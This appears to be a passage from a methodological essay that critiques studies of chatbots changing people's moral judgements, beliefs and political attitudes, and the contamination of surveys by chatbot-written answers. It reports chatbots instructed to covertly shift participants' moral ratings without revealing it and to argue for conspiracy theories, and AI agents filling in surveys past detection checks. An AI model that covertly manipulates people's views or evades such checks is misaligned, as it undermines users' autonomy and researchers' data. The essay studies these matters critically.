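The participants' advice could provide evidence that does not depend on how anyone read the portraits, and it clearly showed traces of the conversations. The researchers compared each text with the messages from the writer's own chatbot and with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's content words that also appeared in the messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the writer's own conversation. The longest shared sequence averaged only about one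 and a half content words, so people picked up vocabulary and ideas without copying sentences. Those who picked up more did not shift their values detectably more, and neither did those who rated the chatbot more highly.

Rahman and colleagues did not score what the advice recommended. If people who had talked to a chatbot were more likely to tell the man to take the better-paid job, or the 23-year-old to move out, that would support the rise in Self-Enhancement with evidence from outside the questionnaire. In a two-dimensional map of all 200 second-round texts by meaning, the dilemma accounted for 81% of the variation and the experimental group for 0.6%. The conversations evidently caused no large change in what people wrote about, but the map could easily miss whether a text about a job offer ends by telling the man to accept it. Participants wrote their advice before filling in the questionnaire,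 so a difference in recommendations could also mean that they had inferred their values from what they had just written, as the essay writers may have done. Giving a random half of the participants the questionnaire first would show whether the shift depends on the writing.

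## A chatbot that argued about moral judgements

The shift towards success and power had almost disappeared by the end of a half-hour session. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a shift that was still there two weeks later. They instructed their chatbot to change people's minds about how wrong certain acts are. The title claims a change in values, but the participants rated eight particular wrongdoings.

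### Five minutes about a manager and his relative

At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults read eight one-sentence scenarios. In one, a manager promotes his relative despite her poor performance. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment the person deserved, also from 1 to 9. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and receiving written replies, and rated the same scenario again.

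For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as the pressure the person in the scenario was under. If the rating was below 5, it emphasized factors such as foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It was instructed never to reveal what it was doing. For the other four scenarios, participants chatted with it about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

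All 47 participants had given at least one rating above 5 that the chatbot then tried to lower, but only 26 had also given one below 5 that it tried to raise.

| Scenarios | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

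The ratings in the first two rows differed significantly from their starting points both times, but those in the last row did not. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but neither later change was significant. Ratings in the leniency condition fell by another 0.17 points between the second and third occasions, and so did ratings of the scenarios that nobody had discussed.

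Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the influence. That doesn't follow, because someone can notice that a chatbot keeps making excuses for the manager and still find it pleasant and persuasive. The researchers don't report asking participants what the chatbot was trying to do.

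### Ratings that drift back by themselves

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way when people are asked again, even without a chatbot. Suppose Ines would usually rate the manager at 7, but her clinic has just promoted the owner's nephew, so she gives an 8. Two weeks later she is less annoyed and gives a 7. In the measurement model, her first answer contained a positive error. Ratings above 5 contain more positive errors than negative ones, so if researchers select those ratings and ask again, the average will fall. Ratings below 5 will rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

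Its expected size depends on the reliability of the ratings, which here is the correlation between two ratings of the same scenario by the same people:

expected second rating = mean + reliability × (first rating − mean)

If ratings have a mean of 5.5 and a reliability of 0.7, people whose first rating is 7.5 should give an average second rating of 5.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 6.9, even without a chatbot. Ratings in the leniency condition started at 7.48 and ended at 6.81, so regression to the mean could account for nearly all of the lasting fall.

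A reliability of 0.7 is realistic. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. The same people judged them again about a week later, and nobody tried to persuade them of anything in between. The two sets of ratings correlated at .66 on average. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

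Regression explains less of the rise in the strictness condition. The same formula predicts an increase from 3.19 to 3.88, but the average after two weeks was 4.67.

These calculations assume that all the scenarios have the same true mean. If people generally condemn the teacher more than the others, with an average of 7, then a rating of 7.5 is only half a point above that average, and we should expect it to fall to 7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 7.35. The more the true means differ, the less of the fall is due to regression. They probably differ more than a pilot study with 42 people suggests. The eight scenarios had averages between 4.57 and 4.90 in the pilot, but each average had a standard error of about 0.4, and the researchers had chosen the eight from a pool of 80 because they were close to the overall average.

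The scenarios in the unrelated-chat condition don't solve the problem as they stand. They include both high and low first ratings, which drift in opposite directions and largely cancel out, so we would expect a flat average even if every extreme rating moved towards the middle.

The same problem affects the study's overall measure of persuasion, which divides the change in each rating by the first rating. In the persuasion condition, a change counts as positive if it goes the way the chatbot was pushing. In the unrelated-chat condition, only a rise counts as positive. By the formula above, an 8 drifts to 7.25 and a 4 to 4.45 without any persuasion. If the chatbot had been pushing the 8 down and the 4 up, the persuasion condition would score (0.75/8 + 0.45/4) ÷ 2 = 0.10, and the unrelated-chat condition would score (−0.75/8 + 0.45/4) ÷ 2 = 0.01. The real scores after two weeks were 0.16 and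 0.03.

### The check in the supplement

Teng and colleagues were aware of the problem. In their supplement, they divide the ratings from the unrelated-chat condition into those that started above 5 and those that started below it, and compare each set with the ratings that the chatbot had pushed in the corresponding direction. For the ratings above 5, they found this:

| First rating above 5 | From before to right after | From right after to two weeks later |
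|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | Fell | No significant change |
| Unrelated chat | No significant change | Fell (p = .005) |

Teng and colleagues take the first column as evidence that the chatbot persuaded people, and the second as evidence that the effect lasted while the other ratings regressed. But both sets of ratings had fallen by the end of the two weeks. The test of a lasting effect is whether the ratings in the top row fell further overall. They never make this comparison between the first and last ratings, and they don't report averages for the divided ratings.

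Even the first column has another possible explanation. People who have spent five minutes talking about cats can still remember that they gave the manager an 8, and they repeat that rating along with any random error in it. People who have spent those minutes discussing the manager are more likely to judge him afresh, and the random error in their first rating may disappear at once. Regression to the mean would then appear immediately in one condition and two weeks later in the other, as in the table. A third chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking a side would show how much of the fall comes from reconsidering it.

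For ratings below 5, the check relies on only about 20 people. Those who had chatted about something else did not change significantly right afterwards, and their ratings had drifted up somewhat by the follow-up. Since the rise in the strictness condition was about twice what regression predicts, the chatbot probably made some judgements stricter for at least two weeks. The evidence for a lasting effect towards leniency is weak.

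In a new study, researchers could avoid the problem by choosing at random which way the chatbot argues, regardless of the first rating. Ratings of 7.5 would then regress equally whether the chatbot argued for leniency or strictness, and any difference between the two would be due to persuasion. Alternatively, researchers could collect two ratings on different days before the conversation, use the first to choose the direction, and measure change from the second. The error that influenced the choice of direction would then not affect the measured change.

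### What persistence can show

Even if some of the shift lasted, participants may have just remembered their earlier ratings, since they rated the same eight sentences each time. Someone who decided after five minutes of discussion that the manager deserved a 6 could give the same rating two weeks later without thinking about him again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between sessions to make this less likely, but Teng and colleagues asked about the same events.

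An answer that someone has learned can last for decades without any change in their values. Someone who learns that Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney, will probably still say so in ten years. Similarly, the chatbot might point out to Ines that a judge in a small town can hardly avoid knowing some of the defendants. She may then be more lenient for the rest of her life towards a judge who tries a friend's case, while caring about impartiality as much as ever. But a real change in her values could wear off in a month if her friends argued her out of it.

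The best-known example of a lasting effect concerns beliefs about facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group talked with the model about something else. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. It had not significantly recovered after ten days or two months.

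Regression to the mean is a much smaller threat here. Participants had to start above 50 to be included, so their ratings should tend to fall, but the same rule applied to both groups. Belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and by 1% in the control group.

These figures come from the original article, which the journal Science has since flagged. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 they posted a correction, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It reduces the number of believers from 2,190 to 2,044 but keeps the main result, a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two independent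 experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Changes in political attitudes seem to last less well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters, argue for British policies by text. They surveyed 2,782 of the participants again 5 to 10 months later. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

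The effect on conspiracy beliefs may have lasted better because the follow-ups came sooner, or because a rebuttal of a specific piece of evidence still applies later, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about policy. Either way, the most durable of these effects is on beliefs about what happened, which are further from values than opinions about policy are, so durability is a poor measure of how deep a change goes.

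A lasting effect does help rule out some explanations. After two months, a participant is unlikely to be in the same mood or to have the chatbot's phrases fresh in her mind. Hackenburg and colleagues add that effects lasting for months are hard to reconcile with people "saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear". This is reasonable for their study, because few people would remember after ten months which side they were supposed to take. The argument is weaker for a follow-up after two weeks, when participants got a link to the same eight scenarios and, if they were slow to respond, a phone call from the experimenter.

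### Scenarios that nobody discussed

In an example from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, someone who values honesty should object to lies told to strangers, friends and colleagues. If a conversation about one lie made her value honesty less, she should also become more tolerant of other lies. When an effect spreads to things the treatment did not cover, researchers call it transfer.

Three of Teng and colleagues' scenarios are about favouritism: the manager, a judge who takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant, and a player who passes the ball only to his close friends. If the chatbot discussed only the manager with Ines and persuaded her to lower her rating, her other ratings would help to show what had changed.

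| What changed | The manager | The judge and the player | The teacher who hits a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her verdict on the manager | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| How much she cares about impartiality | Falls | Falls | Stays the same |
| Her standard for calling something "extremely immoral" | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The last row shows recalibration. Without the teacher scenario, a researcher could mistake it for a change in how much Ines values impartiality, so a good test of transfer needs both related and unrelated scenarios.

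Teng and colleagues report no such comparison, and they gave participants no new scenarios at the follow-up. They could look for transfer in their existing data by checking whether people whom the chatbot had made more lenient about the manager also became more lenient about the judge. New scenarios would be a better test because participants could not repeat an earlier rating. Transfer would also complicate the check in the supplement. High ratings in the unrelated-chat condition fell over the two weeks, which may have been regression to the mean or leniency spreading from the scenarios that participants had discussed.

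One result suggests that the changes did not spread much. The 26 people whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. Teng and colleagues see this as evidence that the chatbot caused the changes. It also means that these people did not simply become stricter or more lenient in general. They could have come to care more about one value and less about another, but a simpler explanation is that they changed their verdict on each act separately.

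The punishment ratings are the study's closest test of transfer, since the chatbot was not told to change them. For the same 26 people, the average rating in the strictness condition rose from 3.23 to 3.94 right after the conversation and to 4.25 two weeks later. Only the two-week rating differed significantly from the initial one. In the leniency condition, the average fell from 6.52 to 6.35 and then 6.23, and neither change was significant. The overall measure, which combines both directions, showed a modest effect right after the conversation and none at the follow-up.

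Teng and colleagues attribute the weak effect on punishment ratings to the chatbot's instructions, which were about immorality, and say that punishment is a separate kind of judgement. If they are right, this counts against their title, because someone who had really come to care less about favouritism would usually want to punish it less, whichever question the chatbot was told to address. An effect confined to one question looks more like the item-specific effects found in randomized trials. But the punishment ratings moved in the expected directions, more than half as far as the immorality ratings, and 26 people are too few to distinguish a weak effect from none.

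### Transfer in the conspiracy studies

In the first experiment of their 2024 study, Costello and colleagues did measure transfer, by also having participants rate 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in them fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group, and the treatment group was still 2.5 points below its starting level after two months. Learning a new answer about one theory, such as the faking of the moon landings, would not easily explain lower belief in another, such as a plot to kill Princess Diana.

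The control group's ratings also show regression to the mean. Their average rating for all 15 theories rose, but their average for the theories they had believed at the start fell by 3.3 points, even though nobody had argued with them about any of these theories.

Participants who noticed that the AI disapproved of conspiracy theories might have lowered all their ratings to seem sensible. The about 1% of participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, provide some evidence against this. Talking with the AI did not significantly reduce their belief in that conspiracy.

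An even better test is to ask about something that happened after the conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with people who believed conspiracy theories about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Two months after an AI talked with them about it, there was a second attempt. The treated participants were half as likely as the control participants to believe conspiracy theories about the second attempt. They could not have remembered a verdict on it from the conversation, so they must have learned something more general, perhaps to wait for evidence. What they learned still isn't necessarily a value, since a person can become more careful about evidence without caring more about truth.

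Transfer is usually weaker than the direct effect. A meta-analysis described in PsyPost's *data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* found larger effects when the arguments addressed the beliefs the questionnaire measured. In the 2024 study, the effect on the 15 theories was 4.7 points, a little over a quarter of the effect on the theory people discussed. If a shift of 0.5 points in a moral judgement transferred in the same proportion, judgements of related scenarios would shift by only 0.14 points. A study would need about 400 people to detect that reliably, assuming that individual changes have a standard deviation of one point. A study with 53 people could easily find no transfer even if values had changed.

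### Behaviour

Researchers can also check whether people act differently. In the second 2024 experiment, participants who had talked with the AI about their conspiracy theory said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it, but few had been willing in the first place. These were still answers to survey questions, and participants may have learned which actions sound sensible as well as which beliefs do.

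People's survey answers can change without a similar change in their actions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told AI models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Belief ratings moved substantially in both directions. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, the arguments against the theory had a large effect and the arguments for it had little. People who had become more inclined to believe the theory may have been embarrassed to promote it, or their new belief may have been too shallow to affect what they wrote.

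Conversely, people can act differently even though their attitudes have barely changed. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk with 14,779 British adults about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight persuasion strategies used, the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.18, and it was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment. With so few conditions, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. But attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. A supporter who signs after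 such a conversation may have needed only a reminder or encouragement, so her signature is not evidence that her values changed.

Repeating the behavioural measure later helps to show whether an AI changed people lastingly or only encouraged them at the time. In their study of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and had an AI try to persuade them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with an unrelated conversation. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the effect was no longer detectable, so there is no sign that the AI made them lastingly more generous.

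A study of favouritism could do something similar. Two weeks after the conversations, participants might divide a bonus between a friend who had done a task badly and a stranger who had done it well. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether the chatbot argued for or against leniency towards the manager, and participants who heard the case for leniency gave more to their friends. Remembering a verdict about the manager could not explain that difference. The result would be much better evidence that the chatbot had changed how much people care about impartiality, especially if ratings of new favouritism scenarios had also shifted and ratings of other wrongdoings had not.

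## Survey respondents who let a chatbot answer

The experiments so far relied on the assumption that participants chose their own answers. If Ines pastes the April questionnaire into a chatbot and copies back its answers, her responses may change even though she hasn't. Researchers who pay strangers to fill in surveys online now have to account for this.

### How many people do it

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked about 800 people on Prolific whether they used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they did. About a quarter of the sample used them sometimes and fewer than a tenth very often, according to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many used a chatbot when the instructions were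 unclear. Users were more likely to be new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated, so AI use could distort comparisons between groups. Many who never used AI thought it would be cheating.

To see how using a chatbot changes survey answers, Zhang and colleagues compared model answers with answers people wrote before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The models' answers were more neutral, more abstract and more like one another, and they contained less dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans.

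The 34% is the share of people who had ever used such help, so the share of AI-written answers in any one survey should be lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* logged the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for pasted text and admissions of AI use in a survey about drones. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform with a long history of poor data.

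Some survey responses come from AI agents that open the page and fill it in without a human. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* checked 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Even the detected agents looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. That paper's lead author works for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests and got much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

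Low rates of chatbot use among respondents may not last. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents complete a survey that had paid people £0.75. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the electricity, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. No single check reliably caught all nine.

Most of these estimates of chatbot use concern written answers, but a values questionnaire consists of boxes to tick. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of the suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. All three chatbots tested on the question got it right, so many of the suspected users had probably pasted in text and then clicked through the boxes themselves without much attention. The keystroke study supports this, since the participants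 it flagged gave less consistent answers on questionnaire scales than the rest.

### How models fill in a questionnaire

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 items about work as those people. They compared these answers with those of all 263 employees in the original survey. For a typical model, the standard deviation of the answers to an item was about half as large as among the employees. The models avoided the ends of the scale, overused the middle, and answered half a point lower on average.

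Their answers were also too consistent across scales. In 67% of cases, two scales meant to measure different things were too closely related to count as distinct, compared with 33% for people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may reduce a profile to one general tendency, such as "hardworking", and apply it to every item.

Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was higher than the human figure in 79% of their comparisons, typically by 0.05. A researcher would probably welcome such an increase, and it may not always appear. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), the models' answers had about half the human variance, but alpha stayed within 0.02 of the human value. Alpha depends on the ratio between the variances of the items and of the total score, and both had shrunk by similar proportions. The missing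 variety was mostly at the bottom of the scale. People who had not used the internet for a month chose the lowest category for 78% of the items about PCs, compared with 17% for models simulating such people.

When survey items are about values, their wording gives the models a hint about which value is being measured. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave two of Schwartz's questionnaires to eight open models, which rated benevolence and universalism above power. The models could usually tell which value an item was about, scoring about 0.7 on a measure where 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.09 when identifying the values in replies to everyday requests, even though human ratings had linked those replies to the same values. Song and colleagues also ranked the values by how likely each model was to produce the replies linked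 to them. This ranking correlated only about 0.3 with the ranking from the questionnaires, and power came out higher than on the longer questionnaire in all eight models.

Rewriting items to hide what they measure might therefore reduce the pull towards desirable answers, but probably not by much. The value an item measured explained 53% of the variation in the models' answers to the original 40-item questionnaire and 43% after rewriting, compared with 23% expected by chance. The drop was not statistically significant, though a similar rewrite of personality items had a clearer effect. Pasting in a long questionnaire all at once could strengthen the pull. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models' personality answers became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations,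 as the models were given more items.

Ines could tell the chatbot about herself first, but it might then give stereotyped answers. When Song and colleagues assigned the models an age, gender, education or political leaning, the models' answers mostly shifted in the same direction as real group differences, but about three times as far. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found no exaggeration for managers and other employees, so the problem may depend on the group or the questionnaire.

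### A second survey with 20% chatbot answers

Suppose everyone answers for themselves in March, and in April a chatbot answers for 20% of the participants, though nobody's values have changed. The averages below are invented, but they follow the pattern Song and colleagues found.

| Value | People | Chatbot | April average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 2.80 |
| Benevolence | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 4.76 |

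Average scores appear to have fallen by 0.20 for power and risen by 0.16 for benevolence. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, these false shifts are about as large as the real effects of the opinionated writing assistants in 2023. The chatbot's answers could also hide a real change. If the participants had come to value power 0.25 points more, those who answered for themselves would average 3.25, and the April average would be 0.8 × 3.25 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 3.0, the same as in March.

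In general,

false shift = share of chatbot answers × (chatbot's average − average those participants would have given)

A control group removes the false shift only if its members use chatbots to answer the survey as often as the treated group does. That is doubtful when the treatment is a month of chatbot use. If 20% of the treated group and 5% of the control group let a chatbot answer, the treatment will seem to have lowered power by 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 points.

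Careless clicking would have the opposite effect. Random clicks on a six-point scale average 3.5, so if 20% of participants clicked at random, the average power score would rise by 0.10 and the average benevolence score would fall by 0.22.

The relations between the items change too. Suppose the questionnaire has three power items with equal loadings, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of .40 with the others. The chatbot's answers average one point lower on each item, have half the standard deviation, and correlate at .80. The covariance between two items in April is then

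0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.2 × (−1)² = 0.52

The last term comes from mixing two groups with different averages. Participants who used the chatbot score low on all three items, which makes the items look more closely related than they are.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each item | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Covariance between two items | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between two items | .40 | .51 |
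| Error variance of each item | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Cronbach's alpha | .67 | .76 |

The chatbot's answers vary less, but the gap between the two groups offsets this, so the overall spread stays the same. A researcher who looked only for shrinking variance would miss the problem.

An invariance test could also miss it. All three items fell by 0.2 and their loadings are still equal, so the data pass at the scalar level, and the model's estimate of how much people care about power falls. Only a test at the strict level, which most applied researchers skip, would detect the drop in error variance. If the chatbot's answers were, say, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points below people's on the three items, the averages would fall by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The intercepts would then no longer match, and the item with the largest gap would tend to get the highest loading.

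(With 20% random clicking instead, the correlation would fall from .40 to about .25. A mixture of careless people and chatbots could leave it almost unchanged.)

### Items on which people and chatbots differ

Differences between items make DIF analysis possible, with chatbots as one group and people as the other. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tried this on two tests: 22 chemistry questions answered by 931 high school students, and 40 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of three companies, took each test 20 times. For each question, the researchers matched chatbots and people on their scores on the other questions.

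The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions, and logistic regression flagged 10. To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people, so that neither method should have flagged anything, and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. Mantel-Haenszel still flagged many questions in some runs. Logistic regression flagged none on the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry questions in more than 10% of the runs. All three were poor questions that hardly correlated with the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend using logistic regression and leaving such questions out.

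The remaining differences made sense to the two chemistry experts who reviewed them. One question, about what table salt is made of, was designed to catch a common misconception, and 87% of the chatbots' answers to it were correct, compared with 56% of the students'. On a question with a diagram that left out the water molecules, 48% of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with 92% of the students'.

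Values questionnaires have no correct answers, but researchers could use them in the same way. Before a study, they could have current chatbots fill in the questionnaire many times. They could then compare the chatbots' answers to each item with those of people who scored similarly on the other items for the same value, and note the items where the two differ. If responses to those items changed most between March and April, a likely cause would be respondents letting chatbots answer.

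This would not have worked in the power example, where the chatbot was a full point lower on every item. Matching treats an equal gap on all items as a real difference in the value, so no item shows DIF. An item with DIF also can't identify an individual chatbot user, because a participant who gives the lowest rating to being in charge may simply dislike it. The list of items goes out of date too, since the older and newer chatbots in the education study had clearly different scores.

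A response shift could affect the same items, for instance if participants had adopted the chatbot's interpretation of them. But a response shift would more often move many people a little, whereas delegated answers should move a minority of participants a long way on all the marked items.

If a questionnaire has enough items, the overall pattern of answers can show that a chatbot filled it in. A simple classifier used questionnaire answers to distinguish every model in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study from real people almost perfectly. Rilla and colleagues' survey had only four self-ratings, and the agents' ratings were hard to tell from people's, but their written answers were clearly different. A values study should therefore include a written question and record whether people paste their answers, even if the researchers don't otherwise need the text.

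Researchers can then run the analysis with and without the suspicious participants. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) did this for four surveys and found that the quantitative results generally held. Preventing AI use takes less work, when it succeeds. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked not to use AI appeared to have used it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well, because 29% of participants then gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

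### An assistant that repeats old answers

A chatbot that has no information about Ines would probably change her answers, but one that has a record of their past conversations could keep her answers the same when they should have changed. Suppose she really has come to care more about success and would now tick 5. Her assistant has their conversations from March, when she seemed only moderately ambitious, so it ticks 4 again.

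Assistants tend to rely on outdated information. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and memory systems on 400 scenarios in which something a user said made an earlier fact obsolete without directly contradicting it. For example, a user who has said they cycle to work mentions a broken leg, then asks for a commuting plan. The best system tested answered 55% of the questions correctly. Changes in values should be harder to notice than a broken leg, because people rarely announce them and may not be aware of them.

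An assistant can produce plausible answers without a copy of the old questionnaire. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models the answers that members of a Dutch survey panel had given before 2023 and had them predict the same people's later answers to other questions. The best versions matched about 53% of individual answers, only slightly more than the 48% matched by a model that knew nothing about the person. They matched the distribution of answers across the whole group much more closely, particularly on stable topics such as politics and values. Models do better with more detailed information. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes simulated versions of 2,058 Americans that predicted about 72% of their answers, which is 88% of the rate at which the people matched their own earlier answers when they answered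 again.

If the 20% of participants who let an assistant repeat their old answers have changed as much as everyone else, the measured average change will be a fifth too small. But heavy users are probably both the most influenced and the most likely to delegate the survey, which would make the error larger. Suppose the 20% who delegate have changed by 1 point and the others by 0.25. The true average change is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, but the survey shows only 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

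The data would also look unusually good. If answers normally correlate at .80 between two surveys, and a fifth of participants give exactly the same answers both times, the correlation rises to about .84. A researcher could easily take this as evidence of a reliable questionnaire and stable values.

Checking for identical answers would catch exact copies, but not an assistant that reconstructs its user's old views from memory. Researchers could instead have a random part of the sample answer in person, without a phone or computer of their own. If these participants had changed by 0.4 points and the rest by 0.2, chatbots answering for the rest would be a likely explanation. People may answer differently when someone is watching, so the researchers should supervise the same participants in March as well.

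## When unchanged answers show that values have not changed

Even when researchers have kept chatbots out of their survey, participants can give the same answers in April as in March although the AI has changed their values. Earlier examples showed this for a single item. Adding items helps less than one might expect, and a reasonable rule for interpreting them can lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Six items and a hidden change

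Six items measure achievement, each with a loading of 0.8. After a month with a chatbot, users care more about achievement, and their average θ has risen by 0.5. This alone would raise the average answer on each item by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 boxes. But the users now also compare themselves with the founders in the chatbot's stories, which lowers all six intercepts by 0.4, so the average answers stay the same. The loadings and error variances also stay the same, so the data pass an invariance test at every level. By the same algebra as for randomized trials, no other test on these answers could detect the shift either.

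Now let two of the items keep their intercepts. Perhaps they ask about concrete choices, such as moving to another city for a better job, while the other four use words like "ambitious" that invite comparison. The two items rise by 0.4 and the other four stay where they were. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Change in θ | Change in four intercepts | Change in the other two intercepts |
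|---|---|---|---|
| Values rose, and people recalibrated on four items | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Values held, and two items are biased | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |

An invariance test would now fail in a large enough sample, but that would show only that the items no longer move together. To choose between the explanations, many researchers would side with the majority of items, as Halpin and Gilbert's robust estimate does. The six rises, divided by their loadings, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the estimate approaches 0 in a large sample, and the researchers would report that values had not changed and two items were faulty. They would be wrong, and a larger sample would only make them more confident. The plain average, about 0.17, is also wrong, but closer to the truth.

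Invariance tests are better at detecting cruder changes. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works*, which defends the tests, reports an experiment in which people answered questions about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. Replacing a concept with nonsense is likely to affect answers to some questions more than others, whereas judging one's own ambition by a stricter standard may lower all the answers together.

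### Anchors, coverage and room to move

Researchers first need a reason from outside the data to trust particular items. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats measurement invariance as a causal claim and represents it with diagrams of arrows. For the six items, one arrow runs from the chatbot to θ, and one runs from θ to each item. An item can serve as an anchor if the chatbot affects the answer only through θ. Researchers can argue for this before they see the results, from the conversations and from interviews about how people understand the item. In the example, such interviews might show that respondents think of other people's careers when they rate their ambition, but not when they consider moving to another city. That would be a reason to trust the two items whose answers changed, even though the other four outnumber them.

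The survey questions also have to cover the values that AI might change. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The PVQ-RR has no item about whether people would rather confide in a person or an AI, so a study that relied on it could miss this change.

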